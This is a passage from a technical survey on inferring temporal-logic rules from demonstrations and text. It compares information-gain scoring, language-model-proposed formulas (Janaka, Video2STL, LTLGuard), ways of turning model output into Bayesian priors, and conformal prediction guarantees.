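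Roy and colleagues tested two algorithms on 12 common specification patterns, using 10,000 acceptable traces of ten steps for each pattern and limiting formulas to size ten. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as restrictive as the true rule in five cases, and the slower one in three. In the other cases, the formula accepted traces that the true rule forbids, even though the algorithms prefer restrictive rules. At least two of the true rules exceeded the size limit, each run had about 17 minutes, and the faster algorithm compared formulas only on short traces. The results therefore show that the search is hard, but they do not show whether preferring restrictive rules picks out the right one. The counts also do not distinguish exact matches from formulas that are stricter than the true rule.

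### Information gain over a prior on traces

Counting accepted traces treats all traces alike, although some are much more likely than others. Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, instead start from a prior over traces, which describes the behaviour one would expect before seeing the data. They then look for a formula that is often true in the data but was improbable beforehand. If β is the share of observed traces that satisfy a formula, γ is its probability under the prior over traces, and L is the length of the traces, the information gain is

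gain = (1/L) × [β ln(β/γ) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − γ))].

The trivial formula "true" has β = γ = 1 and a gain of zero, so it ranks last. Xu and colleagues maximise the gain over formulas that cover a set share of the observed traces and contain only a limited number of connectives such as "and" and "or".

In one test, they hid two patterns in 100 simulated sequences. Each sequence was 100 steps long, with numbers between 1 and 10. The clause "the number is at least 9 at steps 51 and 52" was true in 63% of the sequences and had a prior probability of 14.29%. Its gain was (0.63 × ln 4.41 + 0.37 × ln 0.432)/100, or 0.0062. Another candidate was true in 99% of the sequences, but its prior probability was 78%, so its gain was only 0.0021. The method built its answer from the first clause and recovered both patterns.

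Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had derived the same expression using Bayesian inference in their 2017 paper. They assume a flat prior over the candidate rules and a demonstrator who satisfies the rule with some probability but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The posterior probability of a rule after n demonstrations is then roughly proportional to e to the power of n times the bracketed term, where γ is the chance of satisfying the rule with random actions. Rules that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance get zero posterior probability. Information gain therefore acts as a likelihood, and the prior over formulas is still a separate choice.

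For the table example, suppose random behaviour means choosing one of the six orders at random. The next table shows the resulting weights relative to R0.

| Rule | Probability under random orders | Weight after demonstrations 1 and 2 | Weight after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, place all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1, also plate before fork | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| R2, also plate before glass | 1/3 | 9 | 2 |

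After all three demonstrations, the intended rule, R1, has 73% of the probability among these candidates. After only the first two, the overly strict R2 has 64%. This follows from a theorem in the 2017 paper, which shows that among nested rules all satisfied by the same demonstrations, the most restrictive is always the most probable. R1 ends up most probable partly because the three demonstrations happen to include every order it permits. If the person had shown only demonstrations 1 and 3, a rule allowing just those two orders would be favoured over R1 by 9 to 4.

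Taken too far, a preference for restrictive meanings produces a formula that just lists the demonstrations, while a preference for short wordings produces "true", which allows any behaviour. All three methods guard against the first error by limiting the wording. Roy and colleagues limit the number of subformulas, Xu and colleagues limit the connectives, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues considered only 930 formulas from a small grammar. With that grammar, five demonstrations were enough to find the rule about the wet robot exactly.

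### Where the prior over traces comes from

A realistic prior over traces can prevent some overly strict rules. In the candle example, counting clauses multiplies the odds of "the arm never touches the candle" by 8 after three demonstrations, wherever the candle stands. With a prior over traces, the factor depends on how likely ordinary movements are to touch the candle. If they would touch it half the time, the factor is also 8. If the candle is at the far end and they would touch it only once in a hundred, the factor is a much more sensible 1.03.

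The drawback is that a different prior over traces can reverse the result. In a second test, Xu and colleagues simulated a process in which the numbers tended to fall, and compared it with two priors. Every clause of the inferred formula put an upper limit on the numbers when the prior had no trend, and a lower limit when the prior had an even stronger fall. This dependence on the prior is reasonable if the aim is to tell someone what has changed, but it is less suitable for finding a demonstrator's rule, which does not depend on what an observer expected.

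An unrealistic prior over traces can also favour formulas because they describe physical constraints. In a game of cops and robbers, Xu and colleagues used a prior under which the robber's position at each step is uniformly random and independent of the previous step. If the robber can move only a short distance at a time, almost any formula about staying near a place will look extremely informative, whatever the robber is trying to do. Several of their formulas had probabilities below one in a quadrillion under this prior.

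The same experiment produced a rule of the form "whenever this condition holds, the robber stays in a certain area", which 98% of the traces satisfied. However, the condition held at only 0.07% of the steps, so most of the traces satisfied the rule because its condition rarely held. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked such formulas by the gain plus the share of steps at which the condition holds, and a rule whose condition held at 98% of the steps came first.

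## Language models that write candidate formulas

A size penalty does not depend on what the propositions stand for. It gives "the plate before the fork" (¬f U p) and "the fork before the plate" (¬p U f) the same prior probability because the two formulas have the same size. A language model has been trained on text about laying tables, so the propositions' names alone can lead it to give one order a higher probability.

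The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it for a few formulas and consider no others. This shrinks the support of the prior from millions of formulas to perhaps five, which can easily exclude the true rule. Many systems therefore add a second stage that repairs the candidates with a solver or tests them against recorded behaviour. Systems also differ in whether they give the model a description of the task, traces, or both.

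### Janaka: candidates with holes

Gupta and colleagues built a tool called Janaka for users who have both traces of acceptable behaviour and a description in English. They published it in 2024 and ran their experiments with GPT-4. Janaka works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the traces, the description and a short guide to LTL syntax, and writes five formulas.
2. Janaka scores how well each formula fits the traces. If the best score reaches a set threshold, it returns that formula and stops.
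3. Otherwise, it combines the best-scoring formulas into one tree of operators and propositions, and turns each node into a hole with probability 0.2. The result is a template made for this one task, with blanks for operators as well as propositions.
4. Gurobi, an optimisation solver, fills the holes with whatever gives the highest score it can find within a time limit.

The score is graded, so it can rank formulas that all fit. In one of its two versions, most operators multiply the score by a factor β and each step of delay multiplies it by a factor α, both at most 1. "Eventually" (F) counts only the first step at which its condition holds, while "always" (G) adds up the scores of all the steps. For a three-step trace where p holds at every step, with both factors set to 0.9, G p scores 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.44, F p scores 0.9, and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p scores 0.81.

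The factor β works like a size penalty, and the sum favours "always", more strongly on longer traces. On a very long trace with p at every step, G p would score almost 9 and F p only 0.9. The second version of the score stays between 0 and 1 and gives partial credit. If p first fails at step 10, G p scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 instead of 0, which gives the solver a signal that the formula nearly fits.

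In the main example, a web designer wants a rule about an app's session logs. The propositions are p (a user logs in), q (the user stays logged in), r (the session expires) and s (the user logs out). In the designer's description, a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The true formula is G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))).

GPT-4 wrote F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). Most of this is right, but using F instead of G makes the formula almost trivial to satisfy, because a single step at which nobody logs in is enough. Janaka removed parts of the formula and returned G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))). The human score rose from 0.75 to 4.25, although the scale was supposed to run from 1 to 5.

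The repaired formula is still wrong, but now it is too strict. On finite traces, it requires every step from the login onwards to show the user logged in, logging out or timing out, and the last step to show a logout or timeout. If a user logs out and the log continues for one empty step, the trace violates this formula but not the true one. The solver could very probably have chosen the true formula, because it replaced X ("next") with G ("always"), so that position must have been a hole that X could also have filled. But the score for X comes from a single step, while the score for G is the sum over all the later steps.

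### What the 17 case studies show

Gupta and colleagues tested Janaka on 17 formulas, and the combination improved on GPT-4's formula in 12 of them. Adding traces to the description improved GPT-4's own answers in 10 cases and left their quality unchanged in 3. The researchers judged the final formula good enough to express the intent of the original in 16 cases.

GPT-4 produced nothing useful from traces without a description, and Gurobi found nothing useful within its time limit when it started from an empty template. GPT-4's candidates evidently narrowed the search enough for Gurobi to handle, although some repairs were still slow. In the five cases reported in detail, repairs took between 5 seconds and 48 minutes.

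These tests measure translation more than inference from behaviour. In each case, Gupta and colleagues started from the true formula, generated traces by random walks through its automaton, and wrote a description to match. The description of the login rule restates the formula nearly word for word. The traces are also unrealistic as behaviour, since in one step of the login example the user logs in and out at the same time.

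The scores are also unreliable. In a home security case, the repair raised the fitness score from 1.72 to 4.97, while the human score fell from 3.75 to 2.50. For the login rule, the second version of the fitness score led to G F(p → F(q U (r ∨ s))), which the graders also gave 4.25. On finite traces, this formula constrains only the last step, and any trace that doesn't end with a login satisfies it.

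The detailed results also show the repaired formula that humans scored highest in each case, and a person must know the true rule to give that score. If the count of 12 used the same selection, it overstates how well a user would do by relying on the fitness score. With so few cases and a model that is now several generations old, Janaka is best seen as an early sign that the combination can work.

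### Rules from videos and time series

More recent systems also use a model to choose the form of a rule and determine the details from data. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video of someone doing a task and produces formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to the temporal operators. It uses vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.8, which accept images as well as text.

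The model first lists the events in the video, using a fixed vocabulary. For tasks where a robot arm handles objects, the vocabulary has 11 predicates, such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If it lacks something important, the model has to report the gap instead of inventing a predicate. A second query turns the list of events into a set of formulas without numbers. For pushing a cube, the model wrote seven formulas. One requires the cube to move towards the goal at some point, then reach it within a time limit, and then come to rest within another.

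Atasever and colleagues use 70% of the successful robot runs to fit the formulas' distances and time limits, such as how close counts as "near", and the other 30% to filter the formulas. They keep a formula if about nine in ten of the held-out runs satisfy it. All seven formulas for the cube passed. The filter can remove a formula that is too strict for the robot, but it never removes one for being too lax, because there are no failed runs to compare with.

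The surviving formulas then serve as a reward for training the robot. Averaged over four tasks, the trained robots met the benchmark's success condition at the end of 67.0% of the runs. The figure was 59.5% with the benchmark's hand-written reward and 42.3% with Text2Reward, in which GPT-5.6 writes the reward program directly from a description. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, Text2Reward and the formulas both reached 100% success at every speed.

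These results show that the formulas are useful, but not that they are the rules behind the videos. Neither baseline uses temporal formulas, so the comparison does not show how much of the result comes from the model's choice of formulas and how much comes from the fitted numbers.

In the task of standing a peg upright, the benchmark accepts an upright peg even if the robot is still holding it, but the formula taken from the video also required the robot to let go and the peg to stay still. Robots trained on the formula often released the peg too early and succeeded in only 5% of their runs, against 47% with the hand-written reward. On the other three tasks, success rates averaged 88% with the formulas and 64% with the hand-written rewards.

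Whether the formula was too strict depends on what the person in the video wanted. Letting go may have been part of the task, or it may just have happened next, like the plate going down before the glass in the first two table demonstrations. One video is not enough to tell which, and neither are runs in which the robot always lets go.

*Video2STL* fixes the vocabulary in advance, whereas in *ARM-FM* (2025) models also supply the propositions. They write reward machines from text and images, along with the code that detects when each proposition is true. The reward machines are therefore not limited to propositions that a designer chose by hand, but the detection code can introduce further errors.

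For time series, models have mostly written rules in languages other than temporal logic. In one test of *Argos* (2025), a model received measurements from a computer system and wrote a Python rule for detecting anomalies. The rule flagged any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, just as the engineers' rule did. But repeated trials on the same data produced different rules with different accuracy, so a single answer is weak evidence of which other rules the model might have proposed.

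*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) gives the model labelled series and a written reason for each label. The model then revises its own rules wherever they classify badly, a repair that a solver does in Janaka. GPT-4 was poor at revising its own formulas in Janaka's tests. When Gupta and colleagues gave it the traces in growing batches, it made small additions to its formula each time and the result got worse.

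### When the description is the only evidence

A user may have a description and no traces at all. Neider and Roy trace the methods for this case from sentence parsers, through neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, to language models. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, work with small open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own computers without sending confidential requirements elsewhere. Such models often write invalid or wrong formulas, so LTLGuard adds four aids:

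- a grammar filter, which blocks any next word or symbol that could not continue a valid formula
- a store of 137 example sentences with their formulas, from which it puts the most similar ones into the prompt
- a parser, which returns error messages to the model
- a solver, which checks whether all the formulas can be true together

Andresel and colleagues tested several combinations on 70 requirements. The table shows the percentage of formulas that were equivalent to the expected one.

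| Set-up | Qwen2.5 (14B) | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | Mistral (7B) | Phi-3 Mini (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 68.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
| grammar in the prompt and filter | 50.0 | 27.1 | 5.7 | 15.7 |
| the same, plus examples | 75.7 | 67.1 | 38.5 | 60.0 |
| filter, examples and parser, no grammar in the prompt | 78.6 | 64.2 | 40.0 | 64.2 |
| all of these | 74.2 | 57.1 | 38.5 | 35.7 |

The grammar made more formulas valid but fewer correct. For Mistral-Nemo, valid formulas rose from 51.4% to 85.7% while correct ones fell slightly. A grammar filter restricts the support to well-formed formulas without favouring the correct one among them. The grammar text in the prompt may also distract the models, since three of the four did best without it. Most of the improvement came from the examples.

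The solver's check catches contradictions. Given "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", LTLGuard wrote three formulas, and the solver found that no trace satisfies them all. When Andresel and colleagues changed the second sentence to "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as saying that no request is ever made. The solver again found a contradiction, so in this case the check also exposed a faulty translation.

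But a wrong formula is usually still satisfiable, as when someone says that the plate goes down before the fork and the model writes ¬p U f, which reverses the order. Any one of the three table demonstrations would refute this formula. The person's sentence would also help settle what the first two demonstrations leave open, because it mentions the fork and not the glass.

A sentence can be ambiguous even to a model that makes no mistakes. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at any later one. Cohen, Havelund and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Reframing*, have the model write several readings. They then search for traces on which the readings differ, to help the user choose. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, also use distinguishing traces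 to check what a model has written.

A description can help even if it yields only part of the rule. In an example from Roy and Huang, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another, but says only that a delivery should follow a pickup. This hint becomes G(pickup → F deliver). The learner searches first among formulas that imply it, and needs 16 labelled traces instead of 20 to find the full rule. Roy and Huang suggest that a language model could translate such hints, but they assume the translation rather than testing it.

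### Familiar formulas and familiar benchmarks

A model can propose a formula because the evidence supports it, or because similar formulas are common in the text it learned from. Tests of LTLGuard's store of examples show this influence. Andresel and colleagues tested their best set-up on 36 difficult sentences from an earlier benchmark, 15 of which had the same structure as a stored example. Accuracy was 75.0% with the full store and 50.0% after they removed the overlapping examples. An earlier system had scored higher than that, at 58.3%, using Codex, a larger model, with examples but no help from the user.

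One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The benchmark's answer is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which requires c to hold eventually whenever a or b is false. The model wrote this formula when the store contained a near-copy of the sentence. Without the near-copy, it wrote G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which requires c only when both are false and is at least as natural a reading. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with the near-copy, the model's output changed with it.

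A designer can use examples to teach a model the conventions of a field. Their influence is hard to control when they are in the model's training data, because nobody can remove them for a comparison. Gupta and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on formulas from an earlier paper, but it solved them easily, so they moved on to harder ones. The first formulas may have been easy because they were simple, familiar from training, or both.

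Testing models on newly generated formulas reduces the risk that they have already seen the answers. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 897 generated formulas and 578 rewritten versions of them. Without examples in the prompt, the models' success rate fell as formulas became larger or more deeply nested, and as the text became longer. The benchmark measures a formula's size by the smallest equivalent formula it contains, so needlessly long formulas do not explain the fall. A model's proposals are therefore less likely to include a complicated rule, much as if they came from a prior that penalises size.

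With even less evidence, a language model's habits have more influence on what it writes. In *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)* (2026), a user can give the model the specification of a simple clock and ask for the clock's three most important properties. The specification determines which properties are true, but the model chooses which three to give.

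### The effect of proposition names

The main thing a language model adds to the other priors is its use of names, so it matters how strongly names affect the formulas it proposes. Andresel and colleagues tested this on six sentences of the same form, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped". All six should have the form G(p → F q). On its own, Qwen2.5 wrote this for three of them. For the other three, about delivering messages, shipping orders and completing tasks, it wrote G F q, which on finite traces requires only that q holds at the last step. With the filter, examples and parser, it got all six right. The stored examples use placeholders instead of real names, which may have helped it focus on structure. Six sentences are too few to measure the effect, but they show that the temporal operators can change when the nouns and verbs do.

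*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the reverse task of writing a trace that satisfies a given LTL formula. Işık and Li renamed the propositions in every possible way and checked whether the answers stayed the same apart from the names. GPT-5.2 scored between 78% and 83%, depending on the number of propositions, on a scale from 0% (all answers differ) to 100% (all answers agree).

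They also asked for truth values that satisfy formulas without temporal operators. GPT-5.2 answered 99.7% of these questions correctly, yet its consistency with five propositions was only 1%, meaning that almost every renaming led to a different answer. Some of this variation may be randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But when a model infers a rule from a few traces, many answers fit there too, so the names could affect which rule it proposes without causing an error that a solver would detect.

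Nobody seems to have published a renaming test for inferring temporal formulas from traces. The closest experiment is by Gupta and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 traces without the accompanying descriptions. GPT-4 found nothing useful. The descriptions explained what letters such as p and q stood for, but they also stated the rule, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 had needed the meanings or the rule.

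The table example could distinguish them. A model would receive the first two demonstrations, without a description, under three sets of names: the real names; the letters a, b and c; and the real names with "plate" and "fork" swapped. If it still wrote "plate before fork" with the swapped names, the formula would reflect custom and contradict the evidence, and a check against the traces would reject it.

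The real names could do more harm, because people often put the plate down before the glass as well. The names could therefore lead the model to propose R2, which is too strict but fits both demonstrations.

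## Turning a language model's output into prior probabilities

A prior needs a probability for each formula, so a list of formulas from a language model is not enough. The probabilities can come from the model or from another source, and the choice can change which rule the learner infers. Suppose, in the table example, that a designer describes the task to a model and repeatedly asks for the rule. The model writes R0 (place all three objects) 68% of the time, R2 (also place the plate before the fork and before the glass) 30% of the time, and the intended rule, R1 (the plate before the fork only), 2% of the time.

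### Support, proposal or prior

The designer can use the list only as the prior's support and give the three rules equal probabilities. Janaka and similar systems do something close to this, because they ignore how often the model wrote each formula when they score it.

The designer can instead keep a separate prior, such as the forest prior of Shah and colleagues, and use the model as a proposal distribution, which only supplies candidates to test. The model's favourite formulas then turn up too often, and importance sampling corrects for this. Each sampled formula φ gets the weight

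weight(φ) = P(φ) × P(D | φ) / q(φ),

where P is the designer's prior, D stands for the demonstrations, and q(φ) is the probability that the model writes φ. Leaving out a factor that all three rules share, the forest prior gives R1 a probability of 0.060. This is three times the model's 0.02, so each R1 in the sample counts three times. The forest prior gives R2 only 0.013 against the model's 0.30, so each R2 counts about one twenty-third.

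The designer can instead use the language model's output distribution as the prior. Then p and q are the same and cancel, leaving the likelihood as the only weight. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) describes this cancellation in Large Language Bayes, a method in which a language model writes candidate statistical models for a problem described in words.

The next table shows the posterior after the first two demonstrations. By then the size-principle likelihood has multiplied the odds of R1 over R0 by 4 and the odds of R2 over R0 by 16.

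| Rule | How often the model writes it | Equal probabilities | Model as proposal, forest prior | Model as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 68% | 5% | 57% | 12% |
| R1 | 2% | 19% | 23% | 1% |
| R2 | 30% | 76% | 20% | 86% |

Demonstration 3 rules out R2 in every column. If all further demonstrations follow the intended rule, R1 becomes more probable than R0 after one demonstration with equal prior probabilities, after four with the forest prior, and after six with the language model's prior.

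A designer who uses the output as a prior can easily count the model's probabilities or the demonstrations twice. The samples already contain R0 34 times as often as R1, so weighting each sample by its probability under the model would turn odds of 34 to 1 into 1,156 to 1. Double-counting the demonstrations is harder to notice. If the prompt contains them, the output already reflects them, and the likelihood then counts them again. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) defines the prior as what the language model generates without the observed data, which excludes the demonstrations.

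Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, put evidence in the prompt and still weight it correctly. Their learner infers Python functions from input-output examples and can request the output on further inputs. The prior is the model's distribution when the prompt contains only the initial examples. When too few sampled programs still fit, the learner adds the new answers to the prompt to make the model more likely to write programs that fit. It then weights each fitting program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. For temporal rules, the original prompt could describe the task, and the new prompt could add the demonstrations.

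The likelihood must not depend on wording that a language model chose. Xu shows that it does in Large Language Bayes, because the method replaces the exact likelihood with an approximation that changes when the same statistical model is written differently. In one example, two equivalent programs got weights that differed by a factor of 1.9 with the method's own approximation and by a factor of 6.1 with a cruder one.

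The clause-counting likelihood of Shah and colleagues has the same weakness. G(a ∧ b) is one clause and G a ∧ G b is two, although they accept the same traces, so after three demonstrations the second formula's likelihood is eight times as high. This doesn't matter in their own model, where such rules always take the same form. It can matter when a language model writes the formulas, because models differ in which equivalent form they tend to use. Xu collected 360 programs from six models and found that the share written in one of two equivalent forms ranged from 0% to 100% across models but was stable within each.

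### Formulas missing from the sample

Importance weights can correct a formula's probability only if the formula was sampled. Each sample has a 2% chance of being R1, so the chance that 20 samples all miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If they do miss it and the designer restricts the prior's support to the sampled formulas, the learner can never infer R1, the intended rule. The designer needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of including R1.

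If the model never writes the rule, even unlimited sampling fails. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that importance sampling requires a proposal whose support is at least as large as the target's. Common sampling settings that discard unlikely words can violate this condition by reducing a 2% probability to zero. Roy and Huang similarly object that an earlier system for robot tasks chooses from a restricted set of formulas, generated from a trace and a description, which may not contain the target.

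Missing candidates were common in Chan and Cotterell's experiments. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 1,114 Python functions, starting from one example per function and drawing 64 programs at a time. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the sampled programs fitted all the answers. In a smaller test, accuracy was still rising when they drew 256 programs.

A designer can keep missing formulas reachable by mixing in a prior that covers every formula, such as a grammar prior, with a small weight w:

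P(φ) = (1 − w) × P_model(φ) + w × P_grammar(φ).

Suppose that R0 appears in 14 of the 20 samples and R2 in the other six, and that w is 0.05. The samples then contribute 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, to R0's prior probability. R1 appears in none of the samples, so its probability comes only from the grammar. With three propositions, the grammar used earlier for the table example gives R1 a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which the mixture multiplies by w to give about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. R1 is no longer impossible, but under the size principle it needs 44 demonstrations to overtake R0.

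A more suitable fallback greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. If sets of chains replace the grammar, R1 gets a prior probability of 0.05 × 0.8³ × 0.070, or about 0.0018, and needs nine demonstrations.

The designer can also recombine parts of the formulas the model wrote. Chan and Cotterell mention an earlier system, HySynth, that fits a probabilistic grammar to a model's samples, and the same idea works with clauses. All 20 samples require the three objects, and ¬f U p and ¬g U p each occur in six of them, or 30%. If the prior treats the clauses as independent, R1 gets 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, although it never appeared in the samples. R0 gets 49%, so R1 becomes more probable than R0 after two demonstrations. The drawback is that R2 falls from 30% to 9%, because the two order clauses always appeared together but the prior treats them as independent. A clause that appears in no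 sample still needs a small probability from a fallback prior.

A search can fail to find a formula that has positive prior probability. A learner that draws its candidates from the mixture with the grammar would almost never draw R1. A random walk that adds and removes clauses can find it much more easily, since R1 is one clause away from R0.

### Frequency, token probability and stated confidence

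Counting samples is the simplest way to estimate how probable a formula is under the model, and it requires only the model's text. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang et al., 2025) uses it to translate robot instructions into LTL one operator or proposition at a time. In the paper's example, the method asks a model five times which object the robot should pick up. The model answers "red box" twice, "red package" once and "green bottle" once, and gives one malformed answer. The method discards the malformed answer and merges "red package" with "red box" because the names are similar, so "red box" has a frequency of 75%.

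The designer would merge whole formulas that have the same meaning, for example by converting them to automata. The estimates would still be coarse, since measuring a frequency of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 samples.

A formula that the model outputs often can also be wrong. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 translated each sentence into STL five times. The translations were wrong 37.5% of the time when the five agreed and 77.8% of the time when they disagreed.

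Token probabilities give finer estimates. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact text, so the designer can compare rare formulas even if they never appear in a sample. But each extra token lowers the product, so longer formulas tend to get lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a formula with 15 tokens has a probability of 3.5% and one with 30 tokens has 0.12%. The probability of a meaning is also split among all the texts that express it, and the four clauses of R1 alone can be written in 24 different orders.

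To account for differences in wording, Chan and Cotterell added up the weights of sampled programs that gave the same outputs on 64 test inputs. They also compared token-probability weights with equal weights for all sampled programs that fit. Token-probability weights reduced the average number of examples needed with all six models, in one case from 8.8 to 6.3, but did not significantly change accuracy.

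The resulting probabilities were overconfident. The group of equivalent programs with the highest prior probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. Overconfidence matters here because their learner stops as soon as one group has more than half the posterior probability. They prove that, with exact probabilities, the learner returns a wrong group only if some wrong group fits every answer and had a higher prior probability than the right one. The learner stopped at a wrong program in 34% to 63% of runs, depending on the model.

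A designer can also ask the model to rate how likely each formula is, from 0 to 100. The ratings need not add up to 100, and the question is ambiguous. A model could reasonably rate R0 at 95 because R1 also requires all three objects, even though R0 would then be only part of the rule. Asking about each clause separately avoids this ambiguity, and the ratings could replace the shared inclusion probability of 0.8 in Shah and colleagues' model.

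Wang and colleagues also ran the closest test of stated confidence, in which GPT-5.4 rated GPT-5.2's translations. The table shows how often each score ranked a correct translation above a wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | STL | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| agreement among five translations | 65.5% | 60.6% |
| rating of the formula against the sentence | 63.0% | 65.1% |
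| rating after translating the formula back into English | 63.4% | 69.3% |
| average of agreement and back-translation rating | 70.6% | 71.2% |

Agreement and ratings work better together because agreement reveals sentences where the model's output varies, while back-translation can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. But even the combined score puts nearly three in ten pairs in the wrong order, so it would be a mistake to read a score of 0.8 as a probability of 80%.

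### Asking about traces instead of formulas

A question about a single trace avoids the problem of wording, because formulas with the same meaning give the same answer. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, combine such questions with DISS, the search method that minimises the size of an automaton plus the surprise of the demonstrations. When they asked a language model to write a whole automaton, the result looked random. Questions about traces worked much better. Each round has four steps:

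1. A solver finds two small automata that agree with all the labelled traces so far.
2. The learner picks a trace that only one of them accepts and asks the language model whether the trace is acceptable. "Yes" or "no" adds a label, and "unsure" adds nothing. The learner also asks about some random traces.
3. When the round's queries run out, the solver returns a smallest automaton that agrees with the labels, and DISS calculates its energy.
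4. DISS adds labelled traces that would make the demonstrations less surprising, and the next round begins.

The test problem was the grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The learner had two demonstrations and a written description of the task. In some runs the description stated all three rules, and in others it left out the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. It answered between 0 and 32 queries per round.

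Without queries, no run found an automaton with an energy as low as the true rule's before the rounds ran out. More queries generally led to lower energy. Many runs found the true automaton, and others found one almost indistinguishable from it on that grid. Even when the description stated all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference, because the examples that DISS inferred from the demonstrations supplied the missing information.

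Letting Mixtral answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without that option, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer, which could add features to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. The benefit was largest when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the solver with a classic algorithm for learning automata, which makes many queries that have little effect on the result.

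Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, so the numbers of queries and rounds are a poor guide to what they would need. A sample dialogue in the paper shows the kind of mistake to expect. All seven of Mixtral's answers are correct, but in each one it checks only one of the three rules. A model that checked only for a recharging tile would wrongly accept a robot that goes straight from the water to the recharging tile.

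The language model serves as a proposal distribution. Its answers influence which automata the solver returns, but they are not part of the energy, so the prior still depends only on size. The method needs no importance weights because it looks for the automaton with the lowest energy and does not estimate a posterior. But since the energy leaves out the language model's answers, the description has no direct influence on the choice among the automata found. If the solver returned a smaller automaton that lacked the lava rule but explained the demonstrations well enough, the method would choose it even though the description forbids lava.

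A designer could add the answers to the prior by treating each one as uncertain evidence. If the model is right 90% of the time, a "yes" makes every rule that accepts the trace nine times as probable relative to every rule that rejects it. An "unsure" leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the table example, a "yes" to the order glass, plate, fork would favour R1 over R2 by 9 to 1, and a "no" to fork, plate, glass would favour R1 over R0 by the same factor.

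Wrong answers also do less harm when they are treated as uncertain evidence rather than fixed labels. If ten independent answers are each right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, a solver that has to agree with every label cannot return the true rule, whereas a Bayesian learner would divide that rule's odds by nine for each wrong answer.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

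Because language models are overconfident, some researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. Sundarsingh and colleagues first apply their translator to sentences with known formulas. For each sentence, they record the correct answer's lowest frequency at any step and subtract it from 1. With 99 sentences and a target of 95%, they would take the 95th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set at each step of a new translation contains every answer with a frequency of at least 30%.

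If the set contains one answer, the translator uses it. Otherwise it queries a second language model and keeps only the answers that appear in both models' sets. If several remain, it asks the user. In tests on instructions for delivery robots, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, targets of 95%, 97% and 99% gave success rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, the user had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model.

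The guarantee holds on average over sentences that resemble the calibration sentences, and it assumes that the user picks the correct answer whenever the set contains it. A translator that is right on all easy sentences and on 75% of hard ones meets a 95% target if one sentence in five is hard. For an instruction containing the word "while", Sundarsingh and colleagues had to choose which of two formulas with different meanings to count as correct. If later users mean the other formula, the guarantee no longer holds.

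Unlike a conformal set, a posterior gives the probability of each formula for this person after these demonstrations. A conformal set that contains R0, R1 and R2 does not establish whether R1 is more probable than R2. The frequencies used to produce the set do not establish this either, because the guarantee holds even if they rank the answers badly, although the sets may then be very large. The set also does not change when the demonstrator places the glass first.

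Wang and colleagues argue that a planner can carry out only one formula, so it can't use a set of them. Their method therefore accepts or withholds a single translation. It limits the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong, on average over similar sentences. Of GPT-5.2's STL translations, 48% were wrong, and the method accepted 34.7% of all the translations at a limit of 10%. Since the limit applies to all sentences, including those whose translations are withheld, up to 0.10/0.347, or 29%, of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, between 50% and 65% of the translations were wrong, depending on the difficulty, and the method withheld all of them at the same limit. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas.

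A conformal set can still help a designer build a prior. If the set contains the correct formula for 95% of similar sentences, the designer can spread 95% of the prior over the formulas in the set and leave 5% for a grammar or another fallback. The weight w is then based on data, but the designer has to decide how to divide the 95% among the formulas in the set.

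## How strongly the prior decides which rule is inferred

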